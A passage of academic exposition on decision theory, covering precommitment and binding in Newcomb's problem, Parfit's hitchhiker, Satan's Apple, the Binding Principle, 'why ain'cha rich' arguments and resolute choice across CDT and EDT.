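People can also mispredict their own choices. In an earlier paper with the same title, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if agents have mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. Someone who knows every offer but wrongly expects to refuse the bad ones sees no reason to bind themselves, even if binding is free.

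If the agent discovers the scheme halfway through, it can still bind itself from then on, but "refuse everything" then means keeping what it already has, including any bad bets. A buyer who first hears about the boxes on Monday can still use the free device to commit himself to buying nothing. If he hears about them only after he has paid for one, the best he can do is return it for a fee of less than $0.25.

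## Binding before the prediction in Newcomb's problem

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer benefits from binding himself on Saturday, while he can still influence the seller's prediction. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem, where it is older and widely accepted. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Barnes, Joyce and Meacham for it. Even philosophers who would take both boxes agree that an agent who knows it will face the problem should commit to taking one box before the prediction, and pay to do so if necessary.

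### What the commitment is worth

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent knows, before the predictor makes its prediction, that it will face the problem.
2. If it is still free to choose when it reaches the boxes, it will take both.
3. It can bind itself now to taking only the opaque box.
4. The prediction depends causally on whether the agent has bound itself.

Binding therefore makes the predictor likely to put the million in the opaque box, and CDT counts this as an ordinary effect of binding. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about bound and unbound agents alike. A bound agent then gets the million unless the predictor errs, while an unbound agent always gets the $1,000 but gets the million only if the predictor errs.

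- Bound: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Unbound: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to bind itself. If the predictor's accuracy is r, the commitment is worth

(2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which is positive when r is above 0.5005. EDT recommends taking one box above exactly the same accuracy. Before the prediction, the two theories agree about the value of committing, but an agent that follows EDT has no need to pay for it, because it will take one box anyway.

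The commitment can also be a contract instead of a physical constraint. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) let the agent pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. Under the contract, CDT recommends taking one box, because doing so leaves the agent $1,000 better off than taking both, whatever the opaque box contains. A fine of less than $1,000 would be too small to change CDT's recommendation. A causal decision theorist would sign before the prediction is made but not afterwards. By the formula above, the contract is worth its price if the predictor is right more than 65.05% of the time.

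Ulysses had a different reason for binding himself. He expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) compares the agent's position to a game of Edward McClennen's in which one player, Row, must in effect decide whether to trust another, Column. If Row trusts Column, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by exploiting Row. If Row does not, Column gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by exploiting. Column always does better by exploiting, so Row withholds trust and Column ends up with 2. Committing to cooperate would raise this to 3 if Row knew about the commitment, but would lower it to 1 if Row did not. Similarly, binding oneself to taking one box costs $1,000 and gains nothing if the predictor cannot detect it.

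### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

A driver who is good at reading faces can serve as the predictor. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a reward for taking him home, but can pay only when they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves him in the desert.

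*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, sets the fee at $1,000. Suppose the traveller values his life at $1,000,000 and the driver judges his honesty correctly 99% of the time. If he is going to pay, his prospects are worth 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010. If he is not, they are worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Before the driver decides, he would therefore pay up to $979,010 to bind himself. An enforceable contract would bind him, but the driver does not want the bother of taking him to court.

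Following EDT would not save him. Once he is in town, he can see that the driver has rescued him, so paying her would give him no further evidence of being rescued. The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The agent sees whether the million is there before choosing, and EDT recommends taking both boxes either way. As Meacham points out, a nearly infallible predictor will foresee this, so evidential decision theorists will usually get only $1,000. They would therefore want to bind themselves, before seeing the contents, to taking one box.

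The two theories set different deadlines for doing so:

| When the agent can bind itself to one box | CDT | EDT, opaque box | EDT, transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Binds itself | No need | Binds itself |
| After the prediction, before seeing the contents | Does not | No need | Binds itself |
| After seeing the contents | Does not | Does not arise | Does not |

An agent that follows CDT must commit before the prediction, because a later commitment cannot affect what is in the box. An agent that follows EDT can wait until just before it sees the money, because until then a commitment is still evidence that the million is there. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An EDT agent binds itself by refusing to look, because it knows that it would take both boxes after looking.

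EDT can also recommend a commitment to the act that CDT favours. In Yudkowsky's "Newcomb's Soda", experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it will later receive $1,000,000. The other produces an unconscious desire for vanilla and brings no reward. The subject then chooses an ice cream, and eating vanilla earns $1,000. Of the past subjects who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda. At the moment of choice, the expected value under EDT is therefore $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla. Before the subject drinks anything, however, a commitment to either flavour is no evidence about the soda, so committing to vanilla is worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000. An evidential decision theorist would at that point pay up to $1,000 to prevent itself from choosing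 chocolate later.

### Accepting the commitment but not the act

Two-boxers can endorse committing in advance to take one box while still thinking it rational to take both. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that takes one box without deciding to. Schwarz thinks that nobody can rationally decide to take one box, although a rational agent may end up taking one. Committing before the prediction probably brings the agent a million dollars and costs it only the $1,000 in the second box. Like the buyer bound to buy nothing, a bound agent that could still reason when facing the boxes would pay to get free, here up to $1,000.

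A one-boxer may object that if it is rational to make oneself take one box, it must also be rational to take one box. Parfit uses a robbery case to reject this kind of inference. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and will probably kill them all even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily so irrational that threats and torture do not influence him. Taking the drug is rational, but begging the robber to carry on torturing him is not, even though it would be irrational to end the drug's effects while the robber is there. It can therefore be rational to acquire and keep a disposition while the acts it leads to remain irrational. This refutes the general principle, but it does not show that taking one box is like begging for torture, and one-boxers have other reasons for thinking that taking one box is rational.

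Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, goes further and argues that causal decision theorists should take one box even without a separate act of binding. Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976, but now treats the agent's decision as distinct from the act and able to come much earlier. A decision made before the prediction can cause both the prediction and the act. Deciding on one box then helps bring about the million, so CDT recommends it.

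The obvious difficulty is that most people begin to deliberate only when they are standing in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that they may have been committed to one box all along, by being rational, and that deliberation reveals this to them, but concedes that this may be the weak part of the account. If the agent is committed and will not reconsider, Schwarz's description seems to fit the agent, and there is nothing left to decide. If the agent's deliberation could still go either way, the choice it makes now comes too late to influence the prediction, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

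### Agents that rewrite their own rule

An agent that could rewrite its decision rule would not need a contract. Yudkowsky considers a causal decision theorist that expects to face Newcomb's problem and can add an exception to its rule, telling it to take only the opaque box. If it makes the change before the prediction, it causes the predictor to fill that box. With a perfect predictor, the agent gets $1,000,000 under the new rule and $1,000 under the old one. Yudkowsky calls an agent "reflectively inconsistent" if it would rather have a different rule, and concludes that a causal decision theorist is reflectively inconsistent in this problem unless it values its way of thinking for its own sake.

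Yudkowsky leaves open whether the agent would choose this exact exception or some third rule. By CDT's standard, the best rule is a narrower one, under which the agent takes one box if the prediction depends causally on the rewriting and both boxes otherwise. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon. If a predictor examines it at one o'clock, the exception raises its expected winnings by $979,000, on the figures used above. If a predictor examined it at eleven, the contents of the box are already settled, and the exception would cost it $1,000.

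Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes agents of this kind, and adds that any agents they build will treat the same moment as special. The rule holds even if the predictor at eleven foresaw the whole rewriting. A commenter on *Can you control the past* finds this hardly sane, and concludes that a causal decision theorist cannot repair itself. A two-boxer would reply that there is nothing to repair, since the money is either already in the box or not.

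The exception for early predictions matters only if the agent will be able to recognise them. If it will not, it has to write one rule for both early and later predictions. A rule of always taking one box costs it $1,000 for certain, but if the prediction depends on the rewriting, the rule also raises its chance of getting $1 million from 1% to 99%, a gain worth $980,000. The agent should therefore write that rule if the probability that the prediction will depend on the rewriting is more than about 1 in 980. In practice, a causal decision theorist unsure of the timing would behave much like a one-boxer.

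DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, denies that an agent who commits in advance to taking one box has given up CDT. The agent commits wherever doing so causes others to treat it better, and it need not take one box if it had no chance to commit. A commenter on the post replies that an agent making all these commitments is in effect following a rival theory. But the two theories still differ when the prediction was made before the agent could commit.

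In Meacham's version, the predictor acts before the agent is born, so the agent can never bind itself early enough to influence the prediction. Even if it can bind itself from birth, it will take both boxes and, with a nearly perfect predictor, will almost always get $1,000. The same would be true of a program if the predictor had studied its design before anyone ran it. In the counterpart case for EDT, the agent comes into existence already knowing what is in both boxes. A commitment to take only one would therefore never be good news, so it takes both.

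An agent can have good reason to want a different decision rule even when its present one is not faulty. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent picks a box by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Anyone who could rewrite their rule to meet this demand should do so, but that does not make alphabetical order a good way to choose. Yudkowsky thinks Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how the agent decides. A two-boxer can accept that distinction and still argue that, by the time the agent acts, its decision cannot affect whether the million is in the box.

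### Binding oneself just in case

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the boxes only after the prediction, so nothing prompts it to commit itself beforehand. It could still have committed itself to taking one box as a precaution, in case it ever met such a predictor. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding. It may seem to have no drawbacks, since a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem should make no difference in other situations.

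Schwarz answers with a case called "Newcomb's Revenge". The boxes look the same, but the opaque one contains a million dollars if a demon concluded that the agent would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem, and nothing if it concluded that the agent would take one. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but those who would take both in the original problem will usually find a million dollars more. If the demon is right 99% of the time, a disposition to take one box in the original problem is worth $979,000 there and costs $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. Pre-emptive binding therefore pays only if the original problem is at least about 0.1% more likely than Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz sees no reason to think that either is more likely.

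A commenter objects that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, which resembles Newcomb's original problem, while demons of this kind are rare. This seems right about people, but such cases may not require pre-emptive binding. DiGiovanni argues that trustworthiness is largely a habit built up over time, and that the habit causes others to respond well. A causal decision theorist has an ordinary reason to cultivate it. Anything more would be justified only when someone rewards a disposition that the agent had no causal reason to acquire, and it is harder to say how common these cases are.

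### Comparison with the Opt-Out case

The causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem and the buyer in the Opt-Out case both pay to constrain their later selves, even though their tastes will not change and they will not learn what is in the boxes before choosing. Other agents could secure the same later choices for free. An agent that takes one box of its own accord does not need a $300,000 contract, and a buyer who would turn down the boxes on Tuesday does not need to pay $0.20 on Monday.

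Oesterheld and Conitzer excuse CDT for giving different advice before and after the prediction in Newcomb's problem, because the agent loses causal control over the contents of the opaque box when examined by the predictor. They think it would be hypocritical for evidential decision theorists to complain, since EDT's advice changes in the transparent version once the agent sees the money. They find no such event in the Opt-Out case, where the seller has made her prediction on Sunday and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. A causalist might reply that the purchase itself comes under the buyer's control on Tuesday, but something similar is true of every later choice, so this reply would excuse any inconsistency over time.

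The results also differ. In Newcomb's problem, an unbound agent leaves with at least $1,000, and one that buys the contract expects to be $690,000 richer. The agent with the contract could lose its $300,000 if the predictor makes a mistake, but no loss is guaranteed, whereas the buyer in the Dutch book is certain to lose $0.20.

However, the buyer can lose control and still have a sure loss. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Monday night, after the buyer has answered her offer to cancel the sale. This event now separates the two perspectives, as in Newcomb's problem. But the buyer still expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he still pays $0.20 and has a sure loss.

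The event does change how CDT ranks the buyer's plans on Monday. The table shows the value CDT would give each plan at the time of payment if the buyer could choose any of them then. It leaves out the plan of signing the contract and then breaking it. For the Sunday prediction, it assumes the buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted either box.

| | Newcomb's problem with the contract | Opt-Out, prediction on Monday night | Opt-Out, prediction on Sunday |
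|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Don't sign, take one box: $990,000 | Don't pay, buy nothing: $0 | Don't pay, buy a box: $0.50 |
| Middle | Sign, take one box: $690,000 | Pay: −$0.20 | Don't pay, buy nothing: $0 |
| Worst | Don't sign, take both: $11,000 | Don't pay, buy a box: −$0.25 | Pay: −$0.20 |

In Newcomb's problem, the agent pays to prevent a choice that it would reject if it could make the choice at the time of paying. The same is true of the buyer if the prediction is made on Monday night. His loss is then like that of the ticket holder, who knew that tiredness would change what the ticket was worth to her, but in his case the change is in his control over the boxes. If the prediction was made on Sunday, however, he pays to prevent a purchase that he would make immediately if he could. The usual defence of CDT in Newcomb's problem therefore covers the Dutch book with the Monday-night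 prediction, but not the one that Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed.

Yudkowsky would not accept the defence even in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky thinks paying to decide early makes sense only if those who decide early do better than those who make the same choice later. The predictor treats both kinds of one-boxer alike, so the payment is wasted. A causalist will say that only those who commit early cause the million to be there. Yudkowsky replies that an evidential decision theorist could likewise defend its change of mind about the ice cream by saying that an early commitment to vanilla carries different news from a late choice of vanilla, and that it would be unfair to accept one excuse and not the other. Causalists do have a reason to treat the excuses differently, since they think that effects matter to a choice and news does not. But one-boxers deny this, and Yudkowsky admits that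 the argument only thinly conceals the disagreement.

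## Whether inability to bind oneself excuses a decision theory

Followers of either CDT or EDT can end up wishing they had bound themselves earlier. Arntzenius and colleagues do not count this against either theory. Their main example involves no predictor, and the agent's beliefs and tastes stay the same.

### Satan's Apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. He offers Eve the first piece in one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so within two minutes he has offered her every piece. In Meacham's version, each piece is worth its size to Eve, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, which she values at −10. She knows all this, and she believes that her choice about one piece neither affects nor indicates what she will do about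 the others.

Take any piece n, which is worth (½)ⁿ.

- If Eve takes only finitely many of the other pieces, adding this one keeps the number finite. She stays in Eden and is better off by (½)ⁿ.
- If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will lose Eden whether or not she takes this one. She is again better off by (½)ⁿ if she does.

Both CDT and EDT therefore tell her to take it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with

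(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9

Refusing everything would have left Eve with 0, and stopping after a hundred pieces would have given her almost 1. She can predict all of this at the start, but that does not help her, because there is no last offer from which to start backward induction.

If Eve could bind herself before the first offer, she could commit to taking some large finite number of pieces. No number would be best, but almost any would be good enough. Arntzenius and colleagues compare Eve without this ability to an infinite group of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. None of the advisers has made a mistake, yet together they get Eve expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability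 to self bind".

They admit that an evidential decision theorist might disagree about the advisers. If the advisers are alike, a refusal by number 37 is evidence that the others will refuse too. Eve resembles herself at other times at least as closely as the advisers resemble each other. In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales thinks that on a natural reading of the story, her taking one piece is strong evidence that she will take others. Satan's Apple is therefore a clearer problem for CDT than for EDT.

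### Dutch books with infinitely many bets

Dutch book arguments usually assume that someone who finds each bet in a package favourable must also find the package favourable. Eve's choices are a counterexample, since she rightly wants each piece but not all of them. Arntzenius and colleagues give a similar case with bets on a coin that someone tosses until it lands tails:

- Bet 1 wins $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1, and loses $1 if tails never comes.
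- Bet 2 wins $9 if the first tails comes on toss 2, and loses $4 if it comes on toss 1.
- Bet 3 wins $21 if the first tails comes on toss 3, and loses $10 if it comes on toss 2.

The series continues this way, and every bet has a positive expected value. For Bet 2, it is ¼ × $9 − ½ × $4 = $0.25. But anyone who accepts them all loses $1 however the coin lands. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for example, Bet 2 wins $9, Bet 3 loses $10 and the rest are void. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments that require infinitely many bets have no force, even if others do.

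### The Binding Principle and Meacham's objections

Meacham draws a more general claim from their discussion, the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Adam Elga pointed out that the principle needs a restriction. A rule could tell agents to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. Its terrible advice would affect only agents who cannot bind themselves, but would still count against the rule. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current credences, utilities and available acts.

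Even with this restriction, Meacham rejects the principle. Binding means having extra acts available, so a case with binding is a different decision problem from the same case without it. A theory's good advice in one problem does not make up for its bad advice in another. Telling Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself only tells her that she would be fine in a different situation.

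Meacham supports this with a parallel case, in which a man keeps turning back between Damascus and Aleppo because Death has probably predicted his choice. Some causalists have replied that he could settle on a course if he were able to perform a "mixed act", such as tossing a coin to choose a city. But if Death can't foresee how the coin will land, tossing it completely changes the man's situation, raising his chance of surviving from almost none to even. A "Mixed Acts Principle" would excuse any bad result that arises only for agents who cannot randomise. Meacham finds this implausible. Being able to randomise would be useful, but so would being omniscient, and bad results for agents who aren't omniscient still count against a theory.

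A defender might appeal to the maxim that "ought" implies "can". Meacham accepts that a bad result would not count against any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. But some rules do avoid Eve's disaster without binding. Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", which recommends the act the agent would have wanted to bind itself to, permits her to stop. McClennen's resolute choice requires her to stop if she had planned to.

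### Can Eve be blamed for an option she lacks?

The parallel with randomising is questionable. A coin gives the man a prospect that neither city offered, whereas a binding act, as Meacham defines it, only takes Eve to an outcome she could already have reached through ordinary choices. Comparing Eve's problem with and without binding therefore shows that CDT ranks her possible outcomes sensibly, and that the trouble comes from having to decide about one piece at a time. This identifies the source of the problem but does not yet excuse the theory, since most agents have to decide one thing at a time.

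A better defence is that Eve never has the option of stopping. When Satan offers her piece 101, she can refuse it, but that does not commit her to refusing the later ones. She will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces and will stay if she takes finitely many, whether or not she takes this one. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that being unable to bind oneself makes one irrational. They also reject special norms for whole sequences of choices. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, so someone whose every choice is rational is beyond criticism.

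In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, Hedden (2013) raises the possibility that rationality requires the ability to bind one's later selves, in which case Eve would be at fault for lacking it. This is plausible for weak-willed people, who fail to do what they think best when the time comes. But Eve takes piece 101 because that is the rational choice according to her decision theory, not because she gives in to temptation, so blaming her for being unable to stop comes close to blaming the theory.

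Meacham is criticizing the theory rather than Eve, but it is hard to judge one without judging the other. If Eve's choices were not irrational, the theory was not wrong to recommend them. The main question is whether it can be rational to refuse piece 101 when taking it would be better whatever she does about the others. Arntzenius and colleagues think it cannot, so in their view the rival rules avoid disaster only by recommending irrational refusals. Meacham would answer that this assumes the standard theory of rational choice, which defenders of the rival rules dispute.

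Bales defends CDT without appealing to binding. Every series of choices open to Eve is worse than some other, because wherever she stops, she could have taken one more piece. If that were enough to make a series irrational, every series would be irrational. Bales also sees no good reason to count only losses relative to where the agent started.

This seems too lenient. If Eve stops after ten pieces, she misses less than a thousandth of the apple, but if she takes them all, she does about 10 units worse than she could have. One can fault a theory for the second result without requiring it to find the best series, since there isn't one.

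### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The Binding Principle also affects the oldest complaint against CDT. Since one-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars, they can ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The standard reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham accepts that this reply is consistent, but thinks it will not persuade anyone who believes that taking one box is rational. A stronger reply is to find cases in which EDT makes people poor.

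The version with transparent boxes is one such case. Frank Arntzenius devised another, in which the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one, and the agent must bet on every game. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it.

| | Announcement: the bet will win | Announcement: the bet will lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
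| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

Whichever announcement the agent hears, the Red Sox bet is $1 better given that the announcement is true, so EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox every time. Over ten games, this wins once and loses nine times on average, for a total of $2 − $9 = −$7. An agent who follows CDT ignores the announcement because it has no effect on the game. For this agent, a bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70, so the agent bets on the Yankees and makes about $7 over the ten games.

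Binding removes the difference, because before hearing any announcement, evidential decision theorists also expect to make $7 by always betting on the Yankees and to lose $7 by always betting on the Red Sox, so they bind themselves to bet on the Yankees. Since only followers of EDT who have not bound themselves do badly, the Binding Principle implies that the case does not count against EDT. The same is true of the transparent-box case.

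Binding oneself in advance cannot help CDT in Newcomb's problem if the predictor acted before the agent was born. Meacham argues that EDT does not face a matching problem when an agent comes into existence already knowing what is in both boxes, because the complaint has force only if an agent at some point expects to be richer by doing one thing and then does another. An evidential decision theorist who has always known the contents never expects to gain by taking one box, whereas a causal decision theorist expects one-boxers to be rich and still takes both. A principle meant to protect standard decision theory would thus strengthen one of the main arguments against its causal version.

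Causalists have a reply that doesn't depend on binding. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. Taking the second box always adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor left in the other one.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend EDT in the baseball case without appealing to binding. They argue that the case is subtly incoherent, and that the comparison of average returns is taken over the wrong population of acts. The second objection has some force. Whether bettors have just heard that they will win or that they will lose, those who bet on the Red Sox do better than those who bet on the Yankees and have heard the same news. Yankees bettors do better overall only because they hear good news more often. But a two-boxer can say much the same about Newcomb's problem,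 since among people whose opaque box is full, those who take both boxes leave with more.

Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) gives a case without that difficulty. The agent sees how a fair coin has landed and publicly says "Up" or "Down". A demon that has predicted the agent's strategy then guesses how the coin landed. After heads, saying "Up" is clearly best. If the agent says "Up" after heads and "Down" after tails, the demon can tell from the answer how the coin landed, and the agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. If the agent always says "Up", the demon has to guess at random, and the agent is equally likely to get 40, 400, 40 or 28, an average of 127.

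The 400 is available only after heads. After tails, EDT assigns 44 to "Down" and 34, the average of 40 and 28, to "Up", so it recommends "Down". A version of CDT that Gallow defends recommends "Up", and agents who follow it make three times as much on average. Binding would again solve the problem for EDT agents, since before the toss they too would prefer to commit to always saying "Up".

Weatherson wants to discredit the complaint about riches. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, followers of EDT would be richer, although neither theory would change its advice after tails. The comparison therefore measures which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, whereas both theories are about what is best now. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks it is reasonable to judge theories by how good it would have been to adopt them. In an imaginary experiment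 on Newcomb's problem, we could vary the act while keeping the prediction fixed, and two-boxers would do better by $1,000. We could instead vary the theory that people follow and let the predictor respond, and one-boxers would do better. Greene prefers the second experiment but does not think it vindicates EDT, because EDT's followers end up poor when the boxes are transparent. Under the Binding Principle, that failure would not count against EDT.

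### Does the theory recommend itself?

Meacham's notion of a self-recommending rule comes from Skyrms, who asked in 1982 when a decision rule would recommend its own adoption. Nobody should expect a rule to pass this test from every point of view. An agent may expect to forget how a coin landed, to stop caring about happiness and care only about money, or to start drinking if it goes to a bar. It would prefer to act like someone without that problem, but this is not a defect in the rule.

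Even if one sets such agents aside, EDT fails the test when the boxes are transparent, and CDT fails it in Satan's Apple, where taking the first hundred pieces and stopping is far better, by CDT's own standard, than what its followers do. If one considers only agents who can bind themselves, as the Binding Principle allows, both theories pass.

But the test is then very easy to pass. An agent that can bind itself to any plan will pick the one its decision rule ranks highest, so under almost any rule, agents will act in the way the rule ranks highest. CDT would pass in the Opt-Out case, for example, even though a buyer who follows CDT and can bind himself to any plan on Monday commits to a purchase that loses money on average.

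### Books with finitely many bets

Arntzenius and colleagues dismiss Dutch books only when they contain infinitely many bets, but they also use binding to excuse an agent who loses to a book of two bets. Gretel has a credence of ⅓ that a dart has landed in a region R of a board. The board is divided into infinitely many parts, and her credence in R given that the dart is in any particular part is ⅔. She accepts a bet that wins $2 if the dart missed R and loses $3 if it hit, which has an expected value of ⅔ × $2 − ⅓ × $3 = $0.33. The bookmaker then tells her which part the dart is in. She conditionalises and accepts the opposite bet, which wins $2 if the dart hit R and loses $3 if it missed. Its expected value is now also $0.33, but together the two bets lose $1 for certain.

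Conditionalising does not protect Gretel, because there are infinitely many things she might learn. The bookmaker would need a separate conditional bet for each part of the board to get the same result before she learns anything, and coherent credences guarantee safety only against finite sets of bets. Arntzenius and colleagues say she is rational but unlucky, and would commit herself to refusing the second bet if she could.

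It is hard to accept this excuse for Gretel and deny it to other victims of diachronic Dutch books. The agent in the barometer example could also avoid its loss by committing to refuse the later offer. So could someone with cyclic preferences. Hedden describes a person who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple. This person starts with one of each, pays 10 cents for each of three swaps and ends up with the same pies and 30 cents less.

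Hedden thinks such a loss proves nothing by itself, but suggests that cyclic preferences may still be irrational because one cannot have more reason to want apple than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple.

The same approach works for the barometer example. The agent's attitudes already conflict on Monday, and they would still conflict if binding prevented the loss. Gretel's rule agrees with her conditional credences, so any fault must lie in those credences. Binding can therefore remove the loss without removing the fault that the Dutch book was supposed to expose.

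In the Opt-Out case, a buyer pays the $0.20 only if he cannot bind himself, so the Binding Principle excuses CDT for that sure loss. He pays to avoid buying a box later. The principle does not excuse that purchase, because if the seller had made her prediction before he was born, he would still buy a box even if he could have bound himself from birth.

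## Keeping to a plan without being bound

An agent that cannot bind itself might not need to, because a resolute agent escapes many diachronic Dutch books just by keeping to its plan, without paying for a device that forces it to. Critics object that keeping to the plan means passing up an option the agent now prefers, and that this is irrational even when it leaves the agent better off.

### Paying for protection one does not need

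Gustafsson describes a scheme that exploits even foresighted agents with cyclic preferences. Take Hedden's person, who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple, and suppose they start with just an apple pie. A dealer makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as the person accepts one:

1. The person can pay 10 cents to be left alone with the apple pie.
2. If they refuse, they can swap the apple pie for a blueberry pie.
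3. If they refuse again, they can swap it for a cherry pie.

A foresighted person considers the last offer first and sees that they would accept it, because they prefer cherry to apple. At the second offer they would therefore choose between blueberry and cherry, and would take the blueberry. The first offer is then a choice between blueberry pie and apple pie less 10 cents, so they pay 10 cents for a pie they already own. A resolute person plans to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps the pie and the money.

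Losses like this are central to the case for resolve in McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). One of its chapters, *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), describes an entrepreneur who offers a foresighted agent a service for a modest fee. The agent accepts, although it would be better off in every outcome if it did the job itself for free. The ticket holder's dollar and the buyer's $0.20 are fees of this kind. Greene quotes McClennen as describing the project as "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

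McClennen also sets out the obvious objection that agents can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. At each point they will choose as if the problem began there, so those who set out to be resolute will end up behaving like myopic agents. If so, refusing all three offers was never a feasible plan, and the person who paid 10 cents cannot be criticised for failing to follow it, even though it would have been cheaper.

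### Cooperation between selves

McClennen answers that the later self has a reason to cooperate. The ticket holder's case shows how this is meant to work. The table gives the Monday and Tuesday valuations of each outcome.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to pay the dealer, keep the ticket | $8 | $2 |
| Pay the dealer $1, keep the ticket | $7 | $1 |
| Refuse to pay the dealer, sell the ticket | $3 | $3 |

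An agent that relies on foresight pays the dealer on Monday. If it could resolve not to sell, it would keep the ticket for free, which is $1 better by both valuations. On Tuesday the agent would rather sell than keep the ticket, but if it had expected to sell, it would have paid the dealer on Monday. Rabinowicz reads McClennen as saying that later selves should comply with a plan because it is a reasonable compromise from which they all profit, not just because an earlier self adopted it.

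This restricts the cases in which resolve is justified. When the agent did not yet own the ticket and could buy it for $5, a plan to buy and keep it was worth $3 by Monday's valuation and −$3 by Tuesday's. An agent using foresight would decline, which is worth nothing on either day, so the plan would benefit only Monday's self. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, suggests that this restriction is already implausible, because it makes the rationality of resisting temptation depend on whether there was a costly precommitment to avoid.

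Thoma also doubts that a person's successive selves can cooperate at all. If they are separate agents, Tuesday's self had no say in the plan. Tuesday's self is like a farmer who takes a break halfway through his harvest and returns to find that his neighbour has finished it and expects help in return. It might be nice to help, but the farmer never agreed to. If the selves are instead one agent whose preferences have changed, the new preferences have replaced the old, and no one is left to cooperate with. The argument needs the selves to be distinct enough that the earlier one's wishes still count, yet close enough that the later one regards the resolution as its own, and Thoma does not see how both could be true.

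Jaffray is more hopeful, since the selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* models a person as a team over time and explains willpower as team reasoning, in which members ask what the team should do and then do their part. This makes cooperation easier to understand, but Tuesday's self still needs a reason to think as a member of the team when it would gain by leaving.

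### Gauthier's test

David Gauthier defends resolve by assessing ways of deliberating instead of single acts. He starts from Hume's example of two farmers who could help each other with the harvest. Farmer A's field ripens first. Once B has helped him, A would do better not to return the favour. B foresees this and does not help, so each harvests alone, though both would prefer to help each other.

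A could get B's help by sincerely assuring B that he will help him in return, but A can be sincere only if he expects to have a reason to keep his word. Gauthier therefore proposes that, when the time comes, an agent should honour an assurance or resolution if doing so leaves the agent better off than never having made it. By this test, A helps B, and Parfit's stranded traveller pays the driver. According to Gauthier, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it, even when some other act would serve the agent better at that moment.

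Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that this works for the farmers, whose preferences never change, but denies that it works for temptation. Someone on a coffee break wants to watch one episode of a series, knows that after one they will want a second, and so watches none. At every moment they would rather watch one than none, so by Gauthier's test they should resolve to stop after the first and keep to it. But after the first episode they prefer two to one, and the way of deliberating that best serves that preference lets them watch both. Gauthier has replied that even a tempted person usually prefers not to give in on future occasions. Thoma answers that such a person would most like a rule that makes an exception only for today.

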